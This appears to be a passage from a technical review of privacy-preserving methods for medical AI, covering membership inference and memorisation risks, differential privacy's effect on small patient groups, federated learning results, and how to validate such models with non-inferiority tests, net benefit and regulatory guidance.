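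BiomedCLIP was trained on multimodal data, but the audit used only its image encoder. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, is closer to the multimodal case. It attacked Llemr, a language model that answers questions about sequences of laboratory tests, prescriptions and other events but doesn't take images. The study found limited but measurable leakage.

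*Lost in Modality* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, 2025) tested general models that take both images and text. Adding the image made membership inference slightly easier on data like the training data, but masked the membership signal on data from elsewhere. The effect of combining data types may therefore depend on the test set, so a hospital should audit its multimodal model on complete patient records and on each data type alone.

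An audit also has to distinguish memorised patient records from general medical knowledge. A model that adds "diabetes" to a record listing insulin has probably learned a common pattern, but if it adds the same rare combination of diagnoses that one patient had, that patient may be exposed. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that try to make this distinction for models trained on health records.

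### Memorisation can cause wrong diagnoses

Memorisation can harm a patient even without an attacker. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when people return to a hospital whose model was trained on their old records. They again compared models trained with and without a patient's earlier data, this time using ECGs, chest X-rays and emergency records.

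The old records pulled predictions towards the patient's earlier state of health. Someone whose training ECGs were normal could return with a heart attack and get a lower predicted risk because of those ECGs. Sensitivity fell significantly for patients with a new condition, but both sensitivity and specificity rose for patients whose health hadn't changed. That rise would make the model look better than it is.

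Most changes were small, but some exceeded 70 percentage points, and a few appeared more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. On the emergency records, a random forest's predictions changed significantly for 2.25% of later visits, compared with 0.04% for logistic regression.

Removing names makes this harder to prevent, because the hospital no longer knows which returning patients were in the training data. Differential privacy should help, since it also limits how much a patient's records can affect predictions about that same patient. Some of the accuracy lost to noise may therefore have come from memorising patients, and would not have helped them when they developed a new illness.

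### Synthetic patients who are too real

A generator can memorise patients' data too. It may copy a record or image outright, or reproduce enough unusual details for someone to recognise the patient. An attacker might need only the released dataset and something they already know, such as a neighbour's age and rare disease. This is a realistic risk because hospitals make synthetic data to share it, and they can't reliably recall a dataset once others have copied it.

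Attackers can also use membership inference against the generator. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced an attack for medical image generators. A generator may reproduce an image well because it memorised the image or because the image is simple, so the attack corrects for differences in image complexity. It outperformed earlier attacks on several medical datasets, so a generator that passed an older test may still leak.

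#### Why distance is weak evidence

Researchers often treat a large distance between each synthetic record and the nearest real one as a sign of privacy, but this approach has several problems.

The average distance can hide a few copies. If 10 of 10,000 synthetic records are exact copies of real patients, the average barely changes.

The result also depends on how the researchers define distance. A synthetic record may count as distant from a real patient's because 20 laboratory values differ, even though a neighbour would recognise the patient from the rare disease, age and postcode they share. Shifting an X-ray by a few pixels can change almost every pixel value without hiding whose chest it is.

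A small distance doesn't prove a leak either. A generator can match a real record without having memorised it if many patients have nearly identical records, as people with few diagnoses did in the Andalusian diabetes study.

More fundamentally, the distance between synthetic and real records describes one dataset, while privacy depends on how the generator's output would have changed without a given patient. For example, a generator could add 10 to every value in every real record. The synthetic records would all be far from the originals, but anyone who worked out the rule could subtract 10 and recover them.

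A better check is whether the synthetic records are closer to training patients than to similar patients left out of training. If they are clearly closer, the generator has probably memorised some of the training patients. Even if they aren't, a few patients may still be exposed, because average distances can hide them, just as average attack scores can.

#### Can anyone certify synthetic data as anonymous?

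Baschet, Marque and colleagues (2026) argue in a cardiology viewpoint article, *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, that no robust, objective method can establish that a synthetic dataset differs enough from the real one to be anonymous. They call this a fundamental problem that leaves the use of synthetic data legally ambiguous in Europe and the US, however useful the data is.

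Some researchers want every cardiology study that uses synthetic data to test for membership inference and attribute inference. In attribute inference, an attacker uses the synthetic data to work out something sensitive about a known person, such as a diagnosis. These tests are more informative than measuring the distance between synthetic and real records, but passing them shows only that the particular attacks tried failed.

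Differential privacy partly answers their objection because its guarantee holds against any attack. Someone still has to decide how small ε must be for the data to count as anonymous.

### When is a model still personal data?

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted an opinion on AI models trained on personal data. For a model to count as anonymous, its developer has to show that the likelihood of extracting someone's data from it, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Authorities assess this case by case. The opinion includes membership inference among the attacks to consider, so resistance to reconstruction alone may not be enough.

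Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, synthetic records are not anonymous if someone could still identify a patient by means reasonably likely to be used. The same general test applies to other data.

In the US, HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify patient data. They can remove 18 types of identifier, such as names and most dates, provided they don't know that the remaining information could identify someone. Or they can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Neither route sets a value of ε or a specific test for models and synthetic records. A synthetic dataset without any of the 18 identifiers might qualify under the first route even if it closely follows a rare patient's history, so the expert route is better suited to checking for memorisation.

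### Comparing accuracy at equal protection

Suppose a plain federated model has an AUROC of 0.85, a federated model with ε = 1 per patient has 0.80, and a model trained on synthetic data has 0.82. These figures wouldn't show which method is best, because each method protects patients from different people.

| Method | What it protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain federation | Records stay at each hospital | Updates may reveal images, and the finished model may reveal membership |
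| Federation with ε = 1 per patient | The finished model reveals little about any one patient | The server may still see separate updates if it adds the noise itself |
| Synthetic data without a privacy guarantee | Outsiders don't receive the original records | The dataset may copy or reveal patients, with no limit on how much |

Two models can both be called "differentially private" but guarantee very different levels of protection. Ziller and colleagues' model at ε = 10⁹ and a model at ε = 1 both qualify, but only the second has a meaningful guarantee against membership inference.

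A fair comparison depends on what the hospital plans to release and who might attack it. A hospital deciding whether to publish a federated model or a synthetic dataset could give both the same ε and δ per patient, train a classifier on the synthetic data, and test that classifier and the federated model on the same real patients. If the model will stay inside a few hospitals that trust each other, secure aggregation and very little noise may be enough, and the accuracy loss measured at ε = 1 would overstate the loss for those hospitals.

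## Who bears the loss when the average holds up?

A privacy method can make a model much worse for a small group of patients while barely changing its average performance. Suppose 1,000 patients have pneumonia, 50 of them belong to a small group, and a model finds 80% of cases both in that group and among the other patients. If added noise lowers sensitivity to 60% in the small group and changes nothing for the others, the model finds 790 cases instead of 800. Overall sensitivity falls by one percentage point, and all ten of the newly missed patients come from the small group.

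Reporting results for the group separately helps only if the group has enough patients. With 50 cases, the margin of error on sensitivity is about 13 percentage points either way, so a loss of 10 points could go unnoticed.

### How each method can hurt small groups

Clipping and noise weaken what a model learns from rare or unusual patients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed this effect with handwritten digits. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. A model trained without clipping or noise still recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on 8s to 93%. Clipping and noise together, at an ε of about 6, lowered it to 77%, while accuracy on 2s was 98%.

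The network misclassified the 8s for more of the training, so their gradients were longer, averaging 12 at first compared with less than 3 for common digits. In ordinary training, that extra length partly makes up for the small number of examples. Clipping every gradient to a length of 1 removes it. The two or three 8s in a batch of 256 images can then add at most 2 or 3 to the total gradient in any direction, while the images of a common digit can add about 28. Noise with a typical size of 0.8 therefore distorts the 8s' contribution far more than a common digit's.

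Giving rare patients extra weight doesn't easily fix this. If the developer adds the weight before clipping, clipping removes much of it. Adding it after clipping breaks the limit on each patient's influence that the privacy guarantee depends on.

The privacy guarantee doesn't require such a large loss. With an ε of 1 per person, the data from a group of $k$ people can make a result up to $e^k$ times as likely, which for 500 patients is a number with over 200 digits. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) argues that the limits for groups are too weak to explain the losses seen in practice. A private model can't learn much from a single patient with a unique disease, but a better training method could learn more from 500 patients who share one.

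The 2025 paper's method keeps the clipping threshold from falling too low, which improved accuracy on the worst-served class. But *Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that a smaller threshold could delay the growth of accuracy gaps, because it requires less noise for the same ε. Developers therefore have to check the effect on each group when choosing the threshold. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes adjusting the clipping for each group.

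Another option is to give unusual patients less privacy. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), a study of private prediction in healthcare, rejects this because it would make minority patients choose between a model that might leak their history and one that gives them worse care.

When hospitals' models are averaged by number of patients, a hospital with 100 of a federation's 10,000 patients gets 1% of the weight. Its patients would have the same weight in pooled training, so the weighting alone doesn't leave them worse off than pooling would. The extra harm arises because the hospitals' models drift apart during local training, and the average ends up closest to the large hospitals' models.

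Synthetic-data generators can produce too few patients from a rare group. If the group makes up 5% of real patients but 2% of synthetic ones, a classifier trained on 10,000 synthetic records has 200 examples from the group instead of 500. A developer can sometimes generate more, but a generator trained on few such patients may repeat a few patterns.

### When the smallest group loses least

The results of one large medical test don't fit the pattern of small groups losing most. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Private, fair and accurate*, trained a network to detect eight findings on 193,311 chest X-rays from a German hospital, starting from a model pretrained on other chest X-rays. The table gives AUROC by age from the journal version, *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*. The privacy budgets are per image.

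| Age | Training images | No privacy | ε = 7.9 | ε = 0.29 | Loss at ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 91.6 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 5.2 |
| 30–59 | 42,340 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 85.2 | 5.8 |
| 60–69 | 36,882 | 89.7 | 87.3 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| 70–79 | 48,864 | 88.7 | 86.3 | 81.7 | 7.1 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 88.2 | 85.5 | 81.3 | 6.9 |

Accuracy fell least for patients under 30, by far the smallest age group, and most for the largest age group. It fell slightly less for women, who supplied about a third of the images, than for men (6.2 points against 6.8). These differences are small, and the paper reports standard deviations of three to five points.

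Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues think younger patients' X-rays are easier to read because they cooperate better during the examination and have fewer other conditions. For diagnoses too, difficulty may matter more than the number of images. At ε = 7.9, the loss in AUROC had almost no correlation with the number of images showing a finding (0.06), but findings that were already hard to detect tended to lose more.

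With only eight findings, though, the measured correlation of 0.06 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7. Even the least common finding appeared in 6.5% of the test images, so the study can't show what happens to a disease with 50 examples.

The same study also trained a model to detect pancreatic cancer, using 975 patients' CT scans and no pretraining. The age gaps became large under strict privacy. Without privacy protection, accuracy for each age quartile was within two points of accuracy for the rest of the patients. At ε = 0.29, accuracy was 9.0 points higher than the rest for the youngest quartile and 9.5 points lower for the second-oldest. The oldest quartile was only 2.0 points lower and had the highest AUROC, so the effect didn't simply grow with age. Each quartile had about 80 test patients, so a gap of 9.5 points amounts to seven or eight people.

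The researchers conclude that private training worsened discrimination only at very strict privacy budgets. That conclusion is fair for age and sex in these two datasets, but they didn't report results by race or ethnicity.

### Few studies check

In the review by Mohammadi and colleagues, only five of 74 studies looked at patient groups, and one of those five included race. Three of the five tested several privacy budgets, and Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh, the review's last author, was the lead author of all three. None of the five tested a model that combines images with text or blood results.

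The review gives only one specific example of groups that lost more than others, which is certain age groups in a study of speech disorders. It also cites the chest X-ray study as evidence that losses were unrelated to subgroup size, but the correlation of 0.06 in that study was calculated across diagnoses, not groups of patients.

The sources also define fairness measures inconsistently. The chest X-ray study uses "statistical parity difference" for a gap in accuracy between groups, while the review defines it as a gap in the share of patients the model flags. Equal shares can hide missed diagnoses. If 40% of older patients and 20% of younger ones have pneumonia, a model that flags 20% of each group must miss at least half of the older patients who have it. A hospital worried about missed diagnoses should compare sensitivity between groups.

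### Multiple sclerosis in 32 countries

*Personalized federated learning for predicting disability progression in multiple sclerosis* (Pirmani, De Brouwer et al., 2025) reports unusually detailed results for individual sites. The study used records of 26,246 people from 146 centres to predict whether a patient's disability would worsen within two years. Most patients contributed several overlapping episodes, each with its own starting date, and the dataset contained 283,115 episodes in total. The study simulated a federation in which each of 32 countries was a site. Six countries held 82% of the episodes.

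They compared standard federation, in which every country gets the same model, with two kinds of personalisation:

- **Fine-tuning** trains the finished shared model further on each country's own data.
- **Private layers** let each country add up to five layers that it doesn't share, with more layers for countries that have more data. All countries still average the rest of the network.

The study's overall scores give large countries more weight. The table also shows an average that weights the 25 countries with published AUROCs equally, and results for three countries with very different numbers of episodes. The federated results use FedProx.

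| Training | Weighted by size | Countries equal | Czechia (55,435) | Kuwait (5,725) | Oman (969) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard federated | 0.784 | 0.672 | 0.891 | 0.745 | 0.534 |
| Local | 0.798 | 0.780 | 0.867 | 0.916 | 0.798 |
| Pooled | 0.809 | 0.803 | 0.878 | 0.876 | 0.809 |
| Federated, fine-tuned | 0.838 | 0.812 | 0.919 | 0.913 | 0.873 |
| Federated, private layers | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.921 | 0.914 | 0.847 |

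Standard federation was only 0.014 worse than local training in the weighted average, but 0.108 worse when every country counted equally. It beat local training in five of the six largest countries and in one of the other 19. In Oman, the shared model was barely better than guessing, although local training could have produced a useful one.

Pooled training gave Oman's data equally little weight and still worked well there, so low weight can't be the whole explanation. Drift is a more likely cause, because each country's model could train for 10 or 20 passes over local data before the models were averaged.

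#### Whom does personalisation help?

Personalisation helped most where standard federation had done badly. Fine-tuning raised AUROC by 0.34 in Oman and 0.03 in Czechia. But in Kuwait it only brought the model back to about the level of local training, and in the Netherlands local training was still better (0.711 against 0.678). Private layers gave the best result in 11 countries, fine-tuning in six, pooling in five and local training in three.

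Personalisation is riskiest for the countries with the least data, because a model can easily fit the peculiarities of a few patients. New Zealand had 110 episodes. About 66 were used for training, and only about five of those showed worsening. Pooling was best in three of the four countries with the least data in the results. In the UK, which had 221 episodes, pooling scored 0.851, fine-tuning 0.688 and the private-layer method 0.606.

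These figures are very noisy, since New Zealand's test set probably contained about two episodes with worsening. A small hospital deciding whether to use a personalised model likewise has too few patients to tell whether personalisation helped. Pirmani and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped most consistently at sites with a moderate amount of data. For sites with less data, they suggest methods that adjust only a few parameters.

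#### Did personalisation really beat pooling?

The personalised models had a higher average AUROC than the pooled one, but the researchers didn't adapt the pooled model to each country. As with FedMAP, the advantage may come from local adaptation, which is also possible with pooled data.

How they divided the episodes could matter too. They describe splitting each country's data into training, validation and test sets, but don't mention keeping all of a patient's episodes in the same set. If some patients appeared in both training and test data, a model that fitted its local patients closely would look better than it was.

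The private-layer results for small countries are also puzzling. Sites with fewer than about 2,000 episodes got no private layers, so Oman should have had the same model as everyone else, yet its AUROC was 0.847 instead of 0.534. The large countries' private layers may have captured their local peculiarities, which improved the shared model. Or the researchers may have tested each country's model after a round of local training, which would amount to fine-tuning.

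### Can these methods narrow gaps?

Compared with local training, federation can narrow gaps between hospitals. FedMAP improved AUROC at 24 of 25 blood donation centres, and small sites tended to gain more than large ones in the HIV study. But a small hospital's average can improve without the model getting better for its older or ethnic minority patients.

The RoentGen-v2 study reported a narrower fairness gap between patient groups with synthetic data, perhaps because its prompts covered the groups equally. However, its best classifiers were also trained on real X-rays, so the result supports adding balanced synthetic images to real ones. It doesn't show that small groups would keep their accuracy if synthetic images replaced the real ones.

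A gap can also narrow because the model gets worse for everyone. *Privacy at a Price* points out that extreme noise turns predictions into random guesses, which are equally useless for all groups. In a milder example from the chest X-ray study, the accuracy gap for patients aged 80 and over shrank from 2.7 to 1.6 points at ε = 0.29, but their AUROC fell by 6.9 points.

To show that federation or synthetic data generally makes models fairer, researchers would have to find that the worst-served group does better than it would with a model trained on pooled real data, when both models are tuned, rebalanced and locally adapted with equal care. The improvement would have to hold across several diseases and hospital networks, with enough patients in each group to rule out chance. If the method includes differential privacy, the improvement would also have to hold at the ε the hospital plans to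 use.

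## How should utility be demonstrated before clinical use?

Developers can measure the accuracy lost to a privacy method on records that hospitals already hold. To show that the model is good enough for patients, they also have to test it at new hospitals, on live data and with the clinicians who will use it.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison on existing data | How much accuracy the privacy method costs on the same patients | Whether the model works elsewhere |
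| Validation at hospitals that took no part in training | Whether ranking, calibration and thresholds hold for other patients and equipment | Whether the live data feed works, since researchers usually clean the records first |
| Silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its output | Whether inputs arrive on time, and how accurate the model is today | How clinicians respond to it |
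| Prospective study | Whether clinicians make better decisions, or patients do better, with the model | Rare harms and slow changes in behaviour |
| Monitoring after release | Drift, rare failures and over-reliance | What would have happened without the model |

Research on synthetic data often stops at the first stage, internal validation, which uses patients from the same source as the training data. *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 37 studies. The intended application was clinical decision support in 31, but 34 relied solely on internal validation.

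Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, warn against treating success at one level as evidence for the next. They separate six layers between synthetic data and clinical value:

1. Statistical fidelity: the synthetic data have similar distributions to the real data.
2. Biological plausibility: they respect the limits of the human body.
3. Clinical validity: they describe diseases as those diseases really develop.
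4. Downstream model utility: a model trained on them performs well on real tasks.
5. External validity: the results hold at other institutions and with other scanners.
6. Clinical decision utility: using the model improves decisions or outcomes.

A dataset with a few records of pregnant 80-year-olds could do well on the first layer and fail the second. A good result from training on synthetic data and testing on real patients belongs to the fourth layer, and doesn't show whether a doctor would make better decisions. The layers are a way of organising evidence, and Tian and colleagues haven't tested them experimentally. But the last three apply equally to federated and differentially private models.

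### What a fair comparison includes

Developers should compare the privacy-preserving model with a version of it without the protection, a model trained on pooled data, and a local model for each hospital. They should try the same number of settings for each model and give each the same chance to adapt to individual hospitals. They should then test all the models on the same real patients, none of whose data were used for training, tuning or building a synthetic data generator.

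The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Model | Protection | AUROC | Difference from pooled (95% interval) | Predicted ÷ actual cases | Lowest AUROC at any hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, average | Records and model stay at the hospital | 0.800 | −0.060 (−0.075 to −0.045) | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Pooled | None | 0.860 | | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| Federated | Server sees only the sum of the updates | 0.852 | −0.008 (−0.018 to 0.002) | 1.08 | 0.81 |
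| Federated with noise | The same, plus ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁶ per patient | 0.838 | −0.022 (−0.034 to −0.010) | 1.30 | 0.74 |

Federation lowers the AUROC by 0.008 here, and the noise lowers it by another 0.014. The noisy model still scores 0.038 higher than the average local model, but at one hospital it scores only 0.74. Every local model scored at least 0.76, so that hospital would do better with its own model. The noisy model also predicts 30% more cases than occur, an error that AUROC doesn't measure.

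A similar table for age, sex and ethnic groups should include the number of cases in each group, so that readers can tell whether a loss is small or the group has too few cases to measure it. Without the protection column, a reader might compare the last two AUROCs as if both models were equally safe to publish.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

The difference between the federated and pooled models in the table isn't statistically significant, because its confidence interval includes zero. This is weak evidence that they perform equally well, since a study with 20 test patients could easily miss a large drop in performance.

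A non-inferiority test asks whether the data rule out a loss larger than a margin, $M$, that the researchers fixed in advance. If $d$ is the private model's AUROC minus the pooled model's, and $s$ is the standard error of that difference, the private model passes when

$$d - 1.96\,s > -M$$

With a margin of 0.02, the same observed difference can lead to different conclusions:

| Difference | Standard error | 95% interval | Significant? | Non-inferior? |
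|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.008 | 0.005 | −0.018 to 0.002 | No | Yes |
| −0.008 | 0.010 | −0.028 to 0.012 | No | No |
| −0.008 | 0.003 | −0.014 to −0.002 | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the true loss could be as large as 0.028, so the study was too small to determine whether the private model is acceptable. In the third row, the private model is almost certainly worse, but by an amount the researchers had already decided to accept.

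Halving the standard error takes about four times as many test patients. The number of patients needed also depends on how much worse the private model really is. With a margin of 0.02, an 80% chance of passing requires a standard error of about 0.007 if the two models are equally good, but 0.0043 if the private one is really 0.008 worse, which takes 2.8 times as many patients. Testing both models on the same patients makes the standard error of the difference much smaller, because patients who are hard to diagnose lower both scores.

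Random variation in training adds to the uncertainty. Suppose the standard error from the choice of test patients is 0.005, and the difference between the models has a standard deviation of 0.012 from one pair of training runs to the next. With five pairs of runs, the combined standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.005^2 + \frac{0.012^2}{5}} \approx 0.0073$$

An average difference of −0.008 then has an interval of −0.022 to 0.006 and fails. With 20 pairs, the interval narrows to −0.019 to 0.003 and the difference passes. This calculation includes the variation between runs because it tests a claim about the training method. A hospital that only wants to know whether one finished model is good enough can leave that variation out.

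Researchers need to choose the margin before they see the results, because once they have seen an interval that ends at −0.018, they can easily find reasons for a margin of 0.02. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, describes it as essential to specify acceptance criteria, thresholds and statistical methods during planning.

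### Choosing the margin

A margin of 0.02 AUROC is a round number with no clinical meaning of its own. To give it one, developers can translate it into missed patients. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without the disease, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{specificity})\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. At a specificity of 80%, a model with an AUROC of 0.85 has a sensitivity of 73.4%, and one with 0.83 has a sensitivity of 69.4%. Suppose an emergency department sees 10,000 patients a year with a suspected clot in the lung, and 500 of them have one. A loss of 0.02 then means 20 more missed clots a year.

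Clinicians and patients can discuss 20 missed clots more easily than a 0.02 drop in AUROC. If they would accept five missed clots, the AUROC margin should be about 0.005. They might accept more if a radiologist reads every scan anyway, or fewer if the model is used to decide who gets a scan. Real scores rarely follow a bell curve exactly, so it is better to set the margin directly on sensitivity at the threshold the hospital will use, with a second limit on false alarms.

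The non-inferiority margin also has to be smaller than the benefit of pooling data. In the study of six HIV clinics, pooled training beat local training by at most 0.017. With a margin of 0.02, a federated model could have been worse than the clinics' own models and still have counted as non-inferior to the pooled model.

Small permitted losses can accumulate. If a federated model may be 0.02 worse than a pooled one, a noisy version 0.02 worse than the federated one, and next year's update 0.02 worse than the noisy version, the update could be 0.06 worse than the pooled model. Comparing every version with the original pooled model prevents this.

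### Calibration and net benefit

A model can pass on AUROC and still give doctors the wrong risks. Net benefit combines ranking and calibration by counting what happens when doctors act on the predictions. For $n$ patients and a treatment threshold $p_t$,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The last fraction is the harm of an unnecessary treatment relative to the benefit of a necessary one. A doctor who treats patients once their risk reaches 15% is willing to treat about 5.7 patients unnecessarily for each one who needs treatment, so each false positive offsets 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, of a true positive.

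Calibration should be reported alongside AUROC because two models can have the same AUROC but predict different risks. In the earlier pneumonia example, models A and B both have an AUROC of 0.70, but B doubles every predicted risk.

| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.147 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.071 | 0.071 | −0.071 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.100 | −0.500 | 0 |

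At a treatment threshold of 15%, model A's net benefit is 0.029 higher than model B's, equivalent to finding about three more patients with pneumonia per 100 without any extra unnecessary treatment. Model B is no better than treating everyone at this threshold. At 30%, model B's error does no harm because it doesn't move any patient across the threshold. At 50%, using model B is worse than treating no one.

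Decision curve analysis repeats this calculation at every threshold a reasonable doctor might choose and plots the results. Developers can plot the pooled, private and local models together and set a non-inferiority margin in net benefit. A margin of 0.005, for example, allows a loss equivalent to five missed patients per 1,000.

Evaluations should show net-benefit curves for the private and pooled models before and after recalibration. If recalibration closes the gap between the two models, each hospital can correct the private model with its own outcome data. If the gap remains, the private model has lost information about who is sick. Net-benefit calculations assume that doctors follow the model, and only a prospective study can check whether they do.

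### Extra tests for multimodal models

A multimodal model should beat the best model that uses only one kind of data when both have the same tuning and privacy protection. Otherwise the hospital is collecting, linking and exposing more patient data without any benefit.

The next test is to leave out each input in turn, because patients' records often lack one. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.88 with an X-ray, a note and blood results, but 0.80 without the blood results. If a model trained only on X-rays and notes scores 0.86 on the same patients, the hospital should use that model for patients without blood results.

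Blanking out inputs at random isn't quite realistic. Doctors order blood tests for patients who worry them, so patients without results differ from those with results. The test set should also include patients who really lacked an input, whom Lu and Nemati excluded from their ventilator study.

Developers should repeat these tests with and without the privacy method. If blood results add 0.05 to the ordinary model's AUROC but only 0.01 to the private one's, the private model is making little use of them, perhaps because of clipping. The developer could then clip each encoder separately, or drop the blood results and use the whole privacy budget for the other inputs.

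In a federation, the report should also list which inputs each hospital had. If only two of ten hospitals lack written notes, an average over all ten can hide a model's failure at those two.

### When nobody can pool the data

Hospitals that can't combine their records can't train the pooled model for the comparison. There are several substitutes.

If 2,000 of 20,000 patients agree to share their records, researchers can train one model on the pooled records and a federated model on the same records divided among the patients' real hospitals, then compare their accuracy. People who consent may differ from those who don't, and the accuracy gap may change with the amount of data. Repeating the comparison with 500 and 1,000 of the consenting patients would show whether the gap shrinks or grows as data is added.

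Researchers can test the method and code on several public X-ray collections from different institutions, treating each collection as a separate hospital. This exposes the method to real differences in equipment, but the loss in accuracy may be different for the federation's own patients and disease.

Averaging after every step usually matches pooled training, so the hospitals could run this slow version once and use the result in place of a pooled model. This doesn't work for contrastive training or for networks with batch normalisation.

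If none of these is possible, the developer can still compare the model with local training and with current care, but shouldn't claim that privacy protection didn't reduce accuracy. Approval doesn't depend on that claim. A model that is 0.03 worse than a pooled model nobody can build may still be much better than what doctors have now.

### New hospitals

Every hospital that sends updates to a federation has helped develop the model, so testing on that hospital's other patients is internal validation. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration advises that test data should generally come from sites that took no part in development. The draft gives at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example of what may be appropriate.

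A federation of five hospitals loses a substantial share of its training data if it reserves some of them for testing. One alternative is to train the model five times, leaving out a different hospital each time and testing the model there. This shows how well the training method works at a new hospital, though doctors will use a sixth model, trained on data from all five. Under differential privacy, releasing results from the extra runs also uses some of the privacy budget.

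Personalised models need a different test, because each hospital has its own version. Researchers can give a new hospital the shared model, let it adapt the model to a fixed number of its patients, and test the result on later patients. They should repeat this with several hospitals and compare the adapted model with the shared one.

### Silent and prospective trials

A silent trial shows whether the system works under ordinary clinical conditions, where laboratory results may arrive two hours after the doctor has decided, or a new scanner may produce images unlike any in the training data. For encrypted prediction, it also shows whether predictions arrive in time. Lu and Nemati's ventilator model missed most cases among later patients, a failure that a silent trial would reveal before it affected anyone's care.

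The trial has to run until enough patients have had the outcome. With 100 cases and a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. If 5% of patients have the disease and the hospital sees 40 patients a day, collecting 100 cases takes 50 days.

An accurate model doesn't help if doctors ignore its predictions or follow the wrong ones. FDA describes reader studies as the usual main evaluation for AI that helps doctors interpret images. In these studies, doctors read the same cases with and without the model, so the results measure the doctor and the model together. Reader studies can't show what happens to patients afterwards. To measure that, researchers can randomly assign wards or hospitals to use the model or continue with usual care.

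A trial of this kind is a poor way to measure how much accuracy is lost through privacy-preserving training. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 79% between two separate groups would take about 25,600 patients with the disease in each. The comparison on existing data needs far fewer because both models make predictions for the same people. The trial should instead test whether the private model improves on current care.

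Regulators don't always require a prospective trial. When the FDA cleared machine-learning software that predicts unstable blood circulation, it relied on existing intensive care records. Physicians had reviewed the records to establish what had happened to each patient.

### Monitoring

After release, hospitals need to check calibration, sensitivity and missing inputs regularly, for each site and patient group. A federation can do this without collecting the records, because each hospital counts its own predicted and actual cases and secure aggregation adds up the counts. Each hospital also has to check its own figures, because the total can stay the same while the model gets worse at one hospital.

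If a model correctly predicts a high risk of death and doctors respond by saving the patient, the prediction will appear to have been too high. Hospitals can partly correct for this by recording what doctors did after each prediction, but they may still need to keep some comparison with usual care.

IMDRF warns that over-reliance on AI can develop gradually and may not show up in testing or early use. Memorisation can also distort monitoring, so hospitals should report results separately for returning patients whose records were in the training data, if they can still identify these patients.

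Each update to the model adds to the privacy loss of patients whose data are reused. If a hospital retrains every year on many of the same patients at ε = 1, simple addition gives those patients a total ε of 5 after five releases. The developer should plan the privacy budget for the model's expected life and test utility with the amount of noise in that plan.

### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, provide a checklist of 27 items for reporting a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. Several items are especially useful for privacy-preserving models. Researchers should report:

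- how the performance measures cover ranking, calibration and clinical utility
- confidence intervals, including for important patient groups
- any differences in performance between hospitals that they examined
- how they handled missing data, and how users should handle unavailable inputs
- where readers can find the study protocol, or that there wasn't one

No item requires a privacy guarantee, so researchers should add ε, δ, the unit of protection and the accounting method, and state who could see the updates.

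TRIPOD+AI covers reporting, so a paper can follow the whole checklist and still describe a bad study. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for assessing quality, 16 about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover the patients and data sources, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis.

Some of these questions would reveal problems that are common in this field. Two would expose an X-ray model that relies on the radiologist's finished report: whether every input is available when the model makes its prediction, and whether researchers determined the outcome without using the inputs. Others are whether any patients appear in both the training and test data, and whether researchers evaluated calibration and net benefit as well as ranking.

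PROBAST+AI also includes a question on whether developers recalibrated a model after correcting for rare outcomes. Skipping this step may be why the private models looked better calibrated in the chest X-ray study of pretraining.

Collins and colleagues list other guidelines for later stages: DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluation, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for trial results.

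### Medical device rules in the US, EU and UK

None of these three systems specifies how much accuracy a privacy-preserving method may lose. Developers have to show that a federated model is safe and works for its purpose, as they would for any other model.

In the United States, developers bring most AI devices to market by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, or by providing reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. FDA's 2025 draft guidance isn't binding, but it describes the evidence reviewers want to see. FDA recommends that developers keep test data away from the people building the model, report results by patient group, and explain how they chose thresholds and calibrated the output. It also recommends that they describe the training method, such as federated learning, and identify the data behind any pretrained model.

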